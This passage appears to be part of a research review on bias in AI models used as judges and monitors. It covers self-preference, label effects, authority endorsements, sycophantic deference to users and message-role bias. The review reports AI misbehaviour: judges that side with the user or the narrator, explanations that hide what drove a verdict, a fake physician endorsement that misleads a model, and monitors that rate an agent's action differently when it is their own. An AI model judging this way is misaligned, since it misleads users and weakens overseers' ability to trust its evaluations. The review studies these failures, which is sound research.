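Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed both writing style and model names. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence ideas for a story's events, characters, setting and style. Each model made 30 selections of 20 ideas that would work well together. The models wrote no text, so the 300 selections differed only in which ideas they contained.

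The selections still reflected each model's preferences. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

#### Scores without labels

All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the ideas depended on one another, and whether the story seemed worth telling. Without labels, seven of the ten scored their own selections higher, on average, than the other models'. The difference was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

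Chae and colleagues adjusted for how high each judge tended to score and how good each model's selections were. For example, if a judge's average score is 4 and one model's selections usually score a point above average, the judge would be expected to give those selections a 5. If the selections are the judge's own, only a score above 5 counts as self-preference.

After this adjustment, average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the team excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores. Such judges can distort the adjustment. A judge that gives everything a 6 will seem to favour itself if its own selections are weak, because the other judges marked those selections down and it didn't.

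When the team let the size of self-preference vary between the ten judges, it found no significant average effect but a standard deviation across judges of 0.4 to 0.6 points. Some judges may therefore have favoured their own selections while others were harsh on theirs.

#### Scores with true and false labels

To test the label alone, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs for each judge, matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost the same. The two overall scores could differ by at most 0.25 points, and the scores on each criterion by at most one. The judge then scored each selection separately, three times with a label calling it "your own selection" and three times with one attributing it to "another language model", so half the labels were false.

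| Who really made the selection | Label says "your own" | Label says "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, while the true source made almost no difference, partly because the team had chosen pairs with similar scores. More importantly, the label had the same effect whether it was true or false. If the judges recognised their own selections, they didn't use that knowledge to discount a false label.

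All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label. The difference ranged from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as the work of others. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for work labelled as its own, by 0.28 points, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as that of others, by 0.34.

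Ownership may not fully explain the lower scores for "another language model". That label also identifies the selector as an AI, which the unlabelled version didn't. A third label attributing the selection to a person would help separate a penalty for AI work from a penalty for someone else's work.

The team used another model to make the writing styles of 90 research proposals more alike, then repeated the labelled experiment with them. On a ten-point scale, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

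This matters when a system asks a model to review and improve its own draft, because the request identifies the draft as the model's own. Placing text where the model's earlier replies normally go in a chat can also imply that the model wrote it.

### Why a small average can hide large errors

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested a subtler label, the filename. Popov wrote four documents without AI help: a teaching assignment, part of a book, an article about junior chess in Wales and a model answer to an economics exam question. Each document kept the same text but had either a plain filename or one that attributed it to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. Each model rated every combination of document and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 ratings.

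The average effects were small. Compared with a plain filename or "Sergey", the three AI names lowered the marks given by GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.09 points and those given by Gemini 4 Argon by 0.20, but raised those given by Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.12. The largest average effect in the planned comparisons was a 0.28-point rise in Sonnet's marks when a filename named a rival model instead of no one.

Effects on individual documents were often much larger and went in different directions. The table gives two examples. A positive number means the document got a higher mark under the first name in the column heading.

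| Document | Sonnet: "Claude" against rival AI names | Gemini: "Chen" against "Sergey" |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | -0.09 | -0.11 |
| Part of a book | -0.56 | -0.35 |
| Chess article | -0.49 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.75 | +0.24 |
| Average | -0.10 | -0.05 |

Sonnet's own name lowered its score for one document by 0.56 points and raised its score for another by 0.75. Its average suggests only a slight bias against the name because positive and negative errors cancel out, but individual documents still receive the wrong score. Ignoring direction, the four effects average 0.47 points, nearly five times the size of the overall average.

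Such errors can change a decision. Sonnet gave the exam answer an average of 3.56 with the plain filename and 4.25 with Claude's name. If the pass mark were 4, the same answer would usually fail with the plain filename and pass with Claude's name. Correcting for the average bias by adding 0.10 points to every document with Claude's name would make this worse. The exam answer's advantage under Claude's name over the rival names would grow from 0.75 to 0.85.

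The largest difference in marks between two filenames on the same document was 0.39 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.68 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet's difference is substantial because its average marks for the best and worst documents were only 1.9 points apart. With 152 marks for each filename, noise can't explain a difference that large.

Four documents are too few to show how common such effects are, so Popov ran a second study with 90 texts written by AI models. It used eight filenames and produced 25,920 marks. All three judges marked files with people's names slightly higher, by 0.11 to 0.13 points, than files with AI names.

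Popov also estimated how much of the filenames' effect stayed the same from text to text. The share was about 64% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 63% for Gemini 4 Argon, but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so most of the filenames' effect on Sonnet's marks depended on the text.

#### Self-preference returns with full texts

The second study also tested self-preference and found that the text itself affected scores more than the name on it. With plain filenames, Gemini 4 Argon scored texts from its own model family 0.55 points higher than expected, given how harshly it scores overall and the writer's quality. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected, and Sonnet scored its family's 0.28 points lower. Labeling those texts with the judge's own name instead of a rival's added 0.16 points for Gemini and about 0.02 for the other two.

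Chae and colleagues had found almost the reverse, with no average self-preference and a clear label effect. Their judges saw lists of ideas from a shared pool, which offer less to recognise, and less that may suit a judge's taste, than full texts. Their labels were also more direct, since "Your own selection" marks the work as the judge's own, whereas "Claude" in a filename does so only if the judge identifies itself as Claude. The name also evokes Claude's reputation.

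The way a file reaches the judge may also change a label's effect. Popov had to paste the filename into the prompt because the service used for the experiment removed the names of uploaded files. In a small check that ran Sonnet through another Claude model, when the text was pasted in, the exam answer scored 5.57 with a plain filename and 5.58 with Claude's name in it. When Sonnet opened an uploaded file, Claude's name lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49. A label effect measured in one system may disappear or reverse in another.

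### Claimed expertise

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, then swapped the source labels within each pair. They reported that the judges preferred text labeled as coming from experts most, followed by text from other people, AI models and unknown sources.

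The evidence for ranking experts first is weak. The experiment tested the expert label only with GPT-4o, only on the factual questions, and only against an unknown source, never against an ordinary person. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label and 44% when the other answer did, a shift of 18 points. Replacing "expert" with "human" gave a shift of 7 points, which on 100 pairs is a net change of only seven verdicts.

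A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six models, most of them from 2024 or early 2025. When the models compared stories, a human label gave a story an advantage of 7 to 45 points over an AI label. Labelling the author educated rather than uneducated gave an advantage of 8 points with GPT-4o and 74 with Qwen3-235B. Gender and ethnicity labels made little difference on average, although they could still have affected individual verdicts.

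The judges' explanations don't reliably show whether a label affected their verdicts. In the 2025 study, none of the explanations mentioned the label. In the follow-up, education appeared in 76% of Qwen3-235B's explanations for the factual questions, but in only 13% of those for the stories, where the label affected its verdicts most.

Status can also affect a decision without much affecting the quality score. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that telling an AI reviewer who wrote a manuscript, without changing the text, reduced its recommendations to reject by about 25%. The reviewer recommended rejection more often for authors from less prestigious institutions, although it gave their papers nearly the same quality scores. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) also found a strong bias linked to authors' institutions.

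#### Endorsements from students and physicians

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They followed each question with one line stating that a person with a certain level of expertise thought a particular answer was correct. The line gave no argument, and the endorsed answer could be right or wrong.

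Without help, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 54.3% of the questions on MedQA, a medical test set. The table shows how many percentage points each endorsement added to or subtracted from that score.

| Claimed endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | -12.7 | -1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | -4.9 | -3.3 |
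| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | -9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | -35.6 |

An incorrect endorsement from the physician lowered the model's accuracy far more than one from the first-year student, and it also made the model more confident in its answers. A correct endorsement from either student also lowered accuracy, as if a student's support counted against the answer.

Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but relying on a physician can be sensible. With the physician's endorsement, the model was right 92.4% of the time when the physician was right and 18.7% when the physician was wrong. At those rates, the endorsement would improve the model's overall accuracy if physicians were right on more than about 48% of such questions. However, the model had no evidence that a physician had endorsed anything, so anyone who can add a line to the prompt could mislead it by claiming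 the same authority.

The study also provides little evidence about models that reason before they answer. Four of the 11 were reasoning models, but the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write anything first. On MedQA, two of those four scored only 26% and 28% without an endorsement, about the same as guessing among four options. A judge that can work through the question might rely less on the physician's endorsement, or it might find reasons to agree with it.

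### No opponent to challenge the label

In all these experiments, the judge reads texts or endorsements that don't respond to one another. A debate could weaken a label's effect. In the deleted folder example, the defender could answer the security engineer by pointing to a backup of the invoices, and the engineer's title may then have little effect on the judge. The opponent could also question whether the engineer examined the system.

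A debate could also strengthen the effect. The judge might accept the engineer's reply to an objection because of the engineer's job title, then use that reply to dismiss everything the other side said. The label might appear above every speech, and it might matter more when the engineer speaks last. We can't convert a gain of 0.43 points for a list of story ideas into a number of debates won.

Researchers could test this by swapping the source labels on a finished debate while keeping the speeches and their order fixed, then repeating the test with the rebuttals removed. If the labels changed fewer verdicts in the full debate, the rebuttals would be helping the judge rely less on the labels. But in a conversation, the judge also uses speaker labels to follow who is answering whom, so changing them can alter more than the apparent source of the words.

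## Speakers in a conversation: attribution, the first person and the user's side

People who ask an AI model to settle an argument have often taken part in it. They paste in a chat with a partner or flatmate and ask who was right. One of the names in the transcript may then be the user's, and the user may give their account in the first person. Either could affect the verdict, as could whether a claim is attributed to a speaker at all.

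### A statement or a speaker's claim

*DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) had models check the same answer in two forms. In one, the prompt stated that this answer was the correct one to a question and asked, "Is this statement correct?" In the other, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the answer, and the prompt asked, "Is Speaker 2 correct?" Each question came with one right and one wrong answer.

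The team's Dialogic Deference Score measures how much more a model agrees with an answer when it is attributed to a speaker than when it is presented as a statement. The score is the change in accuracy on right answers minus the change in accuracy on wrong ones. In this invented example, a model judges 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each form.

| Form | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
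|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Speaker's claim | 80 | 40 | 70% |

Accuracy on right answers rises by 10 points and accuracy on wrong answers falls by 10, so the score is 10 - (-10) = 20. Overall accuracy stays the same, although the model now accepts 20 more answers. The score equals the rise in acceptance of right answers plus the rise in acceptance of wrong ones, so a score of 20 means the model accepts answers 10 points more often on average. A negative score would mean the model had become more sceptical of speakers.

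Across five models and ten sets of questions, the score averaged 15.9 points in absolute value, while accuracy changed by less than two points. A typical model's agreement rate therefore shifted by about eight points.

In a January 2026 version of the study, with four models, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 33.8, Gemma-3-12B 29.5, GPT-4o-mini 9.0 and GPT-4o -1.1. GPT-4o's overall score was near zero, but it scored -53 on graduate-level science, -47 on competition mathematics and +58 on personal conflicts from Reddit.

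Some individual verdicts are hard to defend. GPT-4o-mini rejected the statement that strong evidence supports moderate wine drinking, citing mixed science, but accepted the same claim when it was attributed to a speaker. It also accepted the statement that humans have 24 ribs, but judged Speaker 2 wrong for saying so "because humans have 24 ribs".

Other changes may be reasonable, because calling something "the correct answer" is a stronger claim than giving it in conversation. On a question about what archaeologists spend most of their time doing, GPT-4o-mini rejected "digging" as the correct answer because it was too simple, but accepted it from a speaker because digging is a main part of the job. A careful person might do the same, so part of the score may reflect a stricter question.

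#### Human and AI speakers

That objection doesn't apply to another test, in which Rabbani and colleagues changed the speakers' labels within the conversation. They used GPT-4o-mini and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 28.0 when the answer was labelled "Speaker 2", 29.5 when the label was "User" and 11.8 when it was "LLM" (large language model). The gap between the human and AI labels was 17.7 points, while names that suggested a gender or ethnicity changed the score by about five points at most.

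Because 11.8 is still positive, the model agreed with the AI speaker more than with the bare statement, although the paper describes the result as a swing from deference to scepticism. The researchers suggest that models are more likely to avoid disagreeing with people than with AI. The model might also have treated AI answers as less reliable, which would lower its agreement even without a tendency to please people. The test covered only one model and one set of questions, so it can't establish the cause.

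The judges' written reasons give some support to the social explanation. GPT-4o-mini classified the reasons for 2,414 changed verdicts. The judge validated the speaker's feelings or situation instead of checking the claim in 26.9% of changes towards agreement, compared with 7.8% of changes towards disagreement. In both groups, the most common fault was reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion. But the experiments with author labels showed that a judge's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its verdict.

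#### Real quarrels on Reddit

The shifts were two to five times as large on conversations from r/AmIOverreacting, a forum where people post a private exchange and ask whether they are overreacting. The team replaced first-person pronouns with speaker labels and wrote two opposite claims about the other person, "Speaker 1 is overreacting" and "Speaker 1 is not overreacting". The models judged each claim both as a statement and as the opinion of Speaker 2, the poster. In the January version, Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4. It accepted correct claims 31 points more often and incorrect ones 55 points more often, so its average accuracy fell by about 12 points.

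The researchers decided which claim was right by reversing the forum's verdict, so if the top reply said the poster wasn't overreacting, they assumed the other person was. Sometimes both people overreact or neither does, which makes the accuracy figures doubtful. The score isn't affected, because it adds up the rises in agreement with both claims, regardless of which is right.

It is less clear how the judges interpreted the question. Speaker 2 is now part of the quarrel, so "Is Speaker 2 correct?" could mean "Was Speaker 2 in the right?" A judge that interpreted it this way and favoured Speaker 2 would say yes to both opposite claims, which would produce a very high score. The researchers also report that the effect reversed when they changed whose judgement the model was evaluating. A judge that agreed with whoever made a claim would have favoured both people, so the reversal suggests that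 the judges were favouring the poster.

#### Corrections that went too far

The team tried two ways to correct Qwen-2.5-7B. On the nine question sets other than Reddit, an instruction to be honest lowered its score from 33.8 to 10.4 without improving accuracy. Further training on example verdicts lowered the score to 9.7 and raised accuracy by 22 points. But each method made the model too sceptical of speakers on three of the nine sets, and the retrained model agreed with every claim about the Reddit conversations.

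Even the successful results are hard to interpret. The scores compare the corrected model's verdicts on speakers with the original model's verdicts on statements, so they don't show whether the corrected model treats speakers and statements alike.

### When one speaker becomes "Me"

A smaller edit can shift blame between the people in a conversation. Farzi, Dietz and Carton (2026), in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, used arguments between Wikipedia editors. Human raters had marked one message in each conversation as a personal attack, always the last one. The researchers replaced one editor's username with "Me" in the speaker labels and the list of possible answers, but left the messages unchanged.

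GPT-4.1-mini and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then answered three questions about each conversation. The first two rows of the table show how often they named the attacker, and the third shows how often they detected an attack.

| Question | Attack shown: usernames only | Attack shown: attacker is "Me" | Attack shown: someone else is "Me" | Attack hidden: usernames only | Attack hidden: attacker is "Me" | Attack hidden: someone else is "Me" |
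|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |
| Who made a personal attack? | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Does the conversation end in a personal attack? | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |

The attacker may not always deserve the most blame, since another editor could have provoked the attack, but who deserves it doesn't depend on the username. Calling the attacker "Me" lowered the share of verdicts against them by 8.2 points when the judges could see the attack. The effect was slightly larger when the judges had less evidence.

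Even when models had detected the visible attack, they blamed the attacker less often if the attacker was "Me" (57.7% against 67.7%), so failure to notice the attack doesn't explain the difference.

#### Why calling someone else "Me" seems to help

Farzi and colleagues suggest that the rise from 66.7% to 70.5% when an innocent speaker is "Me" occurs because judges avoid blaming "Me". With only two people speaking, that leaves only the attacker to blame. This is a simpler explanation than an improvement in the judges' reasoning.

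Suppose a judge picks a culprit at random but never picks "Me", and "Me" is innocent. With two speakers, avoiding "Me" raises the judge's chance of naming the attacker from 50% to 100%. With three speakers the chance rises from 33% to 50%, and with six from 17% to 20%. The gain shrinks quickly as speakers are added, even though the judge's bias stays the same.

The real judges followed a similar pattern. When the attack was visible, calling an innocent speaker "Me" improved their identification of the attacker by 13.1 points in two-person conversations but lowered it by 0.7 points in six-person ones. Part of the two-person improvement therefore comes from having fewer plausible answers, so the drop when the attacker is "Me" measures the bias better.

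#### A bias for the narrator or against a word?

When the attack was visible, calling the attacker "Me" reduced blame by 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 3.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. It also lowered Llama's accuracy in identifying the attacker from 76.2% to 52.1%. All four models still blamed "Me" in some cases. Mistral blamed an innocent "Me" in 21.1% of cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 13.8%.

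Another possible explanation is that the model avoids answering "Me" because, in its own answer, the word could seem to mean the model rather than the user. This would make the model appear to protect the speaker called "Me". The yes-or-no question about whether an attack occurred was the only one that didn't offer "Me" as an answer, and also the only one that the change barely affected. Farzi and colleagues attribute the difference to blame being more subjective. A follow-up could test both explanations by asking for a yes-or-no verdict on each speaker's behaviour.

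The results also come from small or older models and a single website. Because the attack was always the last message, a judge that tends to blame the latest speaker would look more accurate than it is. The study didn't test how the word "Me" affects a judge's verdict when the attack comes early and the other person replies to it.

### The same dilemma with a different narrator

Most people who ask for a judgement write their own account, which an experimenter can retell from another point of view. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in several ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was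 at fault.

Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Running the original prompt again altered about 8%, so those edits had no clear effect. Changing the narration altered 24.3% of verdicts.

The switch between first and third person probably accounts for only part of that figure. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, but a rewrite that stayed in the first person and only removed the forum's jargon changed 21.3%. The judges also received different instructions for each kind of narration, and instructions alone can have a large effect. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts.

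With the new narration, judges less often put all the blame on one side and more often blamed everyone or no one, so the change did not simply help or hurt the narrator. Across all the rewrites, judges changed 54.0% of their original "no one at fault" verdicts but only 8.9% of those blaming the other party.

Telling the judge that the narrator had done nothing wrong often backfired. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four judges originally blamed no one. When he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was at fault, three judges blamed him. Across all posts, such self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points, whereas a tendency to agree with the user would alone have lowered it.

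A much smaller study, *What Did They Mean?* (2026), found that models adopted the narrator's interpretation of an ambiguous situation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person prompts. With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance.

More recent models show little average preference for the person asking. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) took forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and compared responses to the first-person posts with responses to neutral third-person versions. A pair scored 1 if the model blamed the writer less in the first-person version, 0 if it blamed the writer more, and one half if the blame was equal. An average of 0.5 means no overall lean.

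GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56, so its verdicts on the first-person version were more lenient than those on the neutral one 12 percentage points more often than they were harsher. As with the filenames, individual verdicts can change even when the average is near 0.5.

The newer models' neutrality also depended on their instructions. Even an instruction about how to talk to the user changed whom they blamed. When the researchers told the models to show more openness to the user's perspective, Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54.

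### A user's reply against a side-by-side comparison

Moral dilemmas rarely have an agreed answer, so it is hard to say which of two conflicting verdicts is wrong. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. They had eight models answer the questions, then paired each model's answer and reasoning with those of another model that disagreed.

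In one condition, the model received the opposing argument as the user's next message and then chose a final answer. In the other, it saw both arguments together in a fresh prompt and judged which was more accurate. The table shows how often the model chose the opposing answer.

| Model | As the user's reply | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
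| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| Average of all eight | 56.1% | 43.6% |

Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o-mini, accepted the opposing answer more often when it came from a user, although the difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant.

Models abandoned right answers more often in conversation than when the answers were presented side by side (45.2% against 31.1%), but they also corrected more of their wrong ones (66.4% against 55.7%). About half the original answers were right, and whenever the original was wrong, the opposing answer was right, so final accuracy would be about 61% in conversation and 62% side by side. As in *DialDefer*, accuracy barely changes even though the tendency to agree changes much more.

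The comparison changes more than who makes the argument. In the conversation, the opposing argument comes last and the model has already committed to an answer, which should make it harder to persuade. The rebuttal was also worded neutrally, as a request to assess "the following reasoning", with no statement that the user believed it. The order of the texts could therefore explain some of the difference.

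A separate comparison of two messages, neither containing an argument, points more clearly to the user's influence. When a neutral message gave the opposing answer and asked the model to assess it, the model switched 24.1% of the time. When the user wrote, for example, "The answer should be C", it switched 84.5% of the time overall and 75.7% of the time when it had been right. Some models may have read the user's message as an instruction to answer C, though following it would still be a poor way to judge a disagreement.

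Van Nuenen and Sachdeva saw something similar when they gave the models a dilemma without asking for a verdict and had another model sort the replies into the same categories of blame. The share that held the narrator at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of replies gave no verdict. Models that would have blamed the narrator when asked to judge often gave support and practical advice when the narrator seemed to want a conversation.

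### Pleasing the user or repeating a familiar story?

One explanation for these results is that training rewards answers that users like, so the model takes the user's side. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Another possibility is that models have learned from first-person stories to associate "I" and "Me" with being in the right, whether or not those words refer to the user. On the forums in these studies, readers mostly support the person telling the story. They ruled in the poster's favour in 250 of the 280 conversations from r/AmIOverreacting.

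That association could help predict verdicts on forum posts, because people choose which quarrels to post. It doesn't help when a researcher chooses which Wikipedia editor to label "Me", just as a debater's name doesn't help when sides are assigned at random.

The two explanations are difficult to separate because the user is usually also the narrator. The speakers in *DialDefer* are third parties with neutral labels, so neither explanation fully accounts for its results. In the "Me" experiment, "Me" could mean the user or just a first-person speaker. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that models defer more to an opinion in the first person than to one in the third. That finding has the same ambiguity.

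*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) comes closest to a clean test. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about when to wash up, with a full first-person account from each party. They labelled one account "My side of the story" and the other "Their side of the story", then asked the model to side with "You" or "Them". They swapped which account belonged to the user and which came first.

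Both models tested strongly favoured the user. Making a party the user raised the log-odds of a verdict for that party by an average of 9.34 for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B. If the two sides were otherwise evenly matched, GPT-4.1's shift would raise a party's chance of winning from about 1% to 99%.

A habit of writing "You" could contribute to this, because that word always meant the user, but the habit would not explain why models in the other experiment avoided "Me". A preference for the user predicts both results.

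When the user asked GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, its average preference reversed to -5.94, meaning that it now penalised the user. This makes it even less likely that a fixed association between first-person stories and innocence explains the model's preferences. In another test, the model saw a verdict from a copy of itself that didn't know which party was the user. It followed the verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't.

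Learned patterns may still be one source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at successive stages of training. In one test, the model is given a description of a person and their opinion on an issue, then asked for its own view. Agreeing half the time would be neutral. Models trained only to predict text already agreed 71% to 72% of the time, and the finished models agreed 92% to 94%.

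About half of the final lean was therefore present from the start. After a person's biography, an answer that fits that person is a likely continuation, so a model trained to predict text would tend to give one. Later training could turn this tendency into deference to users.

Yang and colleagues found that preference training, the stage that rewards a model for responses people prefer, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Researchers often blame this stage for sycophancy, but most of the tendency was already present by the end of the previous stage, in which models imitate example replies. Human preferences could still have contributed, because many of the example replies came from larger models that had already gone through preference training.

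In the same study, the models judged pairs of posts that told one conflict from each party's point of view. This test cannot distinguish a model that sides with narrators from one that always answers "not at fault". The finished OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, cleared both narrators in 87.5% of pairs. Before any instruction training, it had cleared both in 98.6%, because it answered "not at fault" to almost every post.

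Experiments that separate the user from the first-person narrator suggest that models defer to the user. This evidence comes from only two older models, and the near-neutral results for GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash suggest that the effect may now be much weaker. But those newer models judged one person's account at a time, and nobody has published the two-sided test on them.

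## Judging agents: message roles, ownership and named authors

An agent's log can reach a judge in several ways. A developer can open a new chat and paste the log into a user message, so the agent's commands arrive as text from someone else. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) instead replays the log as a series of chat messages before asking, for example, whether one of the agent's actions made the task fail. A developer can also ask the agent itself, in the chat where it acted, to rate what it just did.

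In the deleted folder example, pasting the log puts the deletion command in a user message. If the developer asks the agent in the same chat, the command is in an assistant message, where the model's own earlier words go. A replay can also put it there, even if a different model gave the command. The deleted folder and the missing invoices are the same in every case.

### When the user and the assistant disagree

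Training could teach a model to rely more on text in one message role than in another. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, using conversations with almost no content. For example, the user says that x is 12, the assistant says that x is 40, and the user then asks for the value of x. Other conversations assigned colours to objects. Neither speaker had better evidence, and each made the last claim equally often.

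The score is the number of answers matching the user minus the number matching the assistant, divided by their sum. A model that gives the user's value 90 times and the assistant's 10 times scores (90 - 10) / 100, or 0.8. A score of 0 means no preference, and a negative score means the model relies more on the assistant.

Of the 52 models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were among those that favoured the user most, with scores close to 0.8. Most Claude 3 models also favoured the user, but the newer Claude 4 and GPT-5 models had little or no preference. Among the open models, those trained only to predict text scored near zero, those trained to follow instructions strongly favoured the user, and reasoning models were close to neutral.

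To find the cause, Pan and colleagues gave two small open models further training. Preference training increased the models' reliance on the user, while training on worked examples of reasoning reduced it. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, but they measured agreement with people's opinions, whereas Pan and colleagues measured a choice between arbitrary values. Training designed to reduce sycophancy hardly changed the user-assistant score, so sycophancy and reliance on the user may be partly separate.

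A model can score near zero without weighing the two speakers carefully. Pan and colleagues examined 200 answers from two reasoning models and found that the models usually returned the most recent value, whoever had given it. Because each speaker spoke last equally often, a model that always did this would score exactly zero. Returning the latest value is a sensible way to track a variable, but a judge that always believed the latest claim in an agent's log would have a strong position bias that this score can't detect.

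After training models on the symbols and colours to favour either the user or the assistant, the team showed them debates in which the two took opposite sides on philosophical and policy questions. The models' final answers shifted towards whichever one they had learned to favour. A researcher who put one debater's speeches in user messages and the other's in assistant messages could therefore give one side an advantage.

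### Errors in the model's own words

Placing an error in the assistant slot also affects whether models correct it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. Tsui's "blind spot" is the share of accuracy that a model loses when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% after its own, the blind spot is 1 - 28/80, or 65%.

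The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply.

Tsui planted these errors, so the figure doesn't show how often models overlook their real mistakes because of the slot. When Tsui put mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected into a user message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest in any slot. Tsui also didn't ask the models in the main experiment to check anything, so their failure to correct an error isn't the same as a wrong verdict.

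Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) did give such an instruction in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its work. In some conditions they also repeated the wrong step word for word, either in a user message, as a calculator's output, or in a block of stored memory in the system message. The table shows how often each model explicitly identified the step as wrong, with 30 tasks per row.

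| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

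Repetition alone doesn't explain the increases. Repeating the wrong step inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Moving a claim outside the model's reasoning isn't always enough either, since Llama-3.3-70B almost never challenged the calculator on maths.

The team kept only tasks where a model had failed to correct the error without the instruction, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The accuracy of the models' final answers also changed little. They often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. That may be enough for someone who only wants the answer, but a judge evaluating an agent has to report the mistake.

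### Rating an action as one's own

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested the effect on monitors, which are judge models that check an agent's actions for errors or danger. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate the same action in different formats:

- **Fresh context:** the action appears in a user message in a new chat.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's last message, and the user then asks for a rating.
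- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

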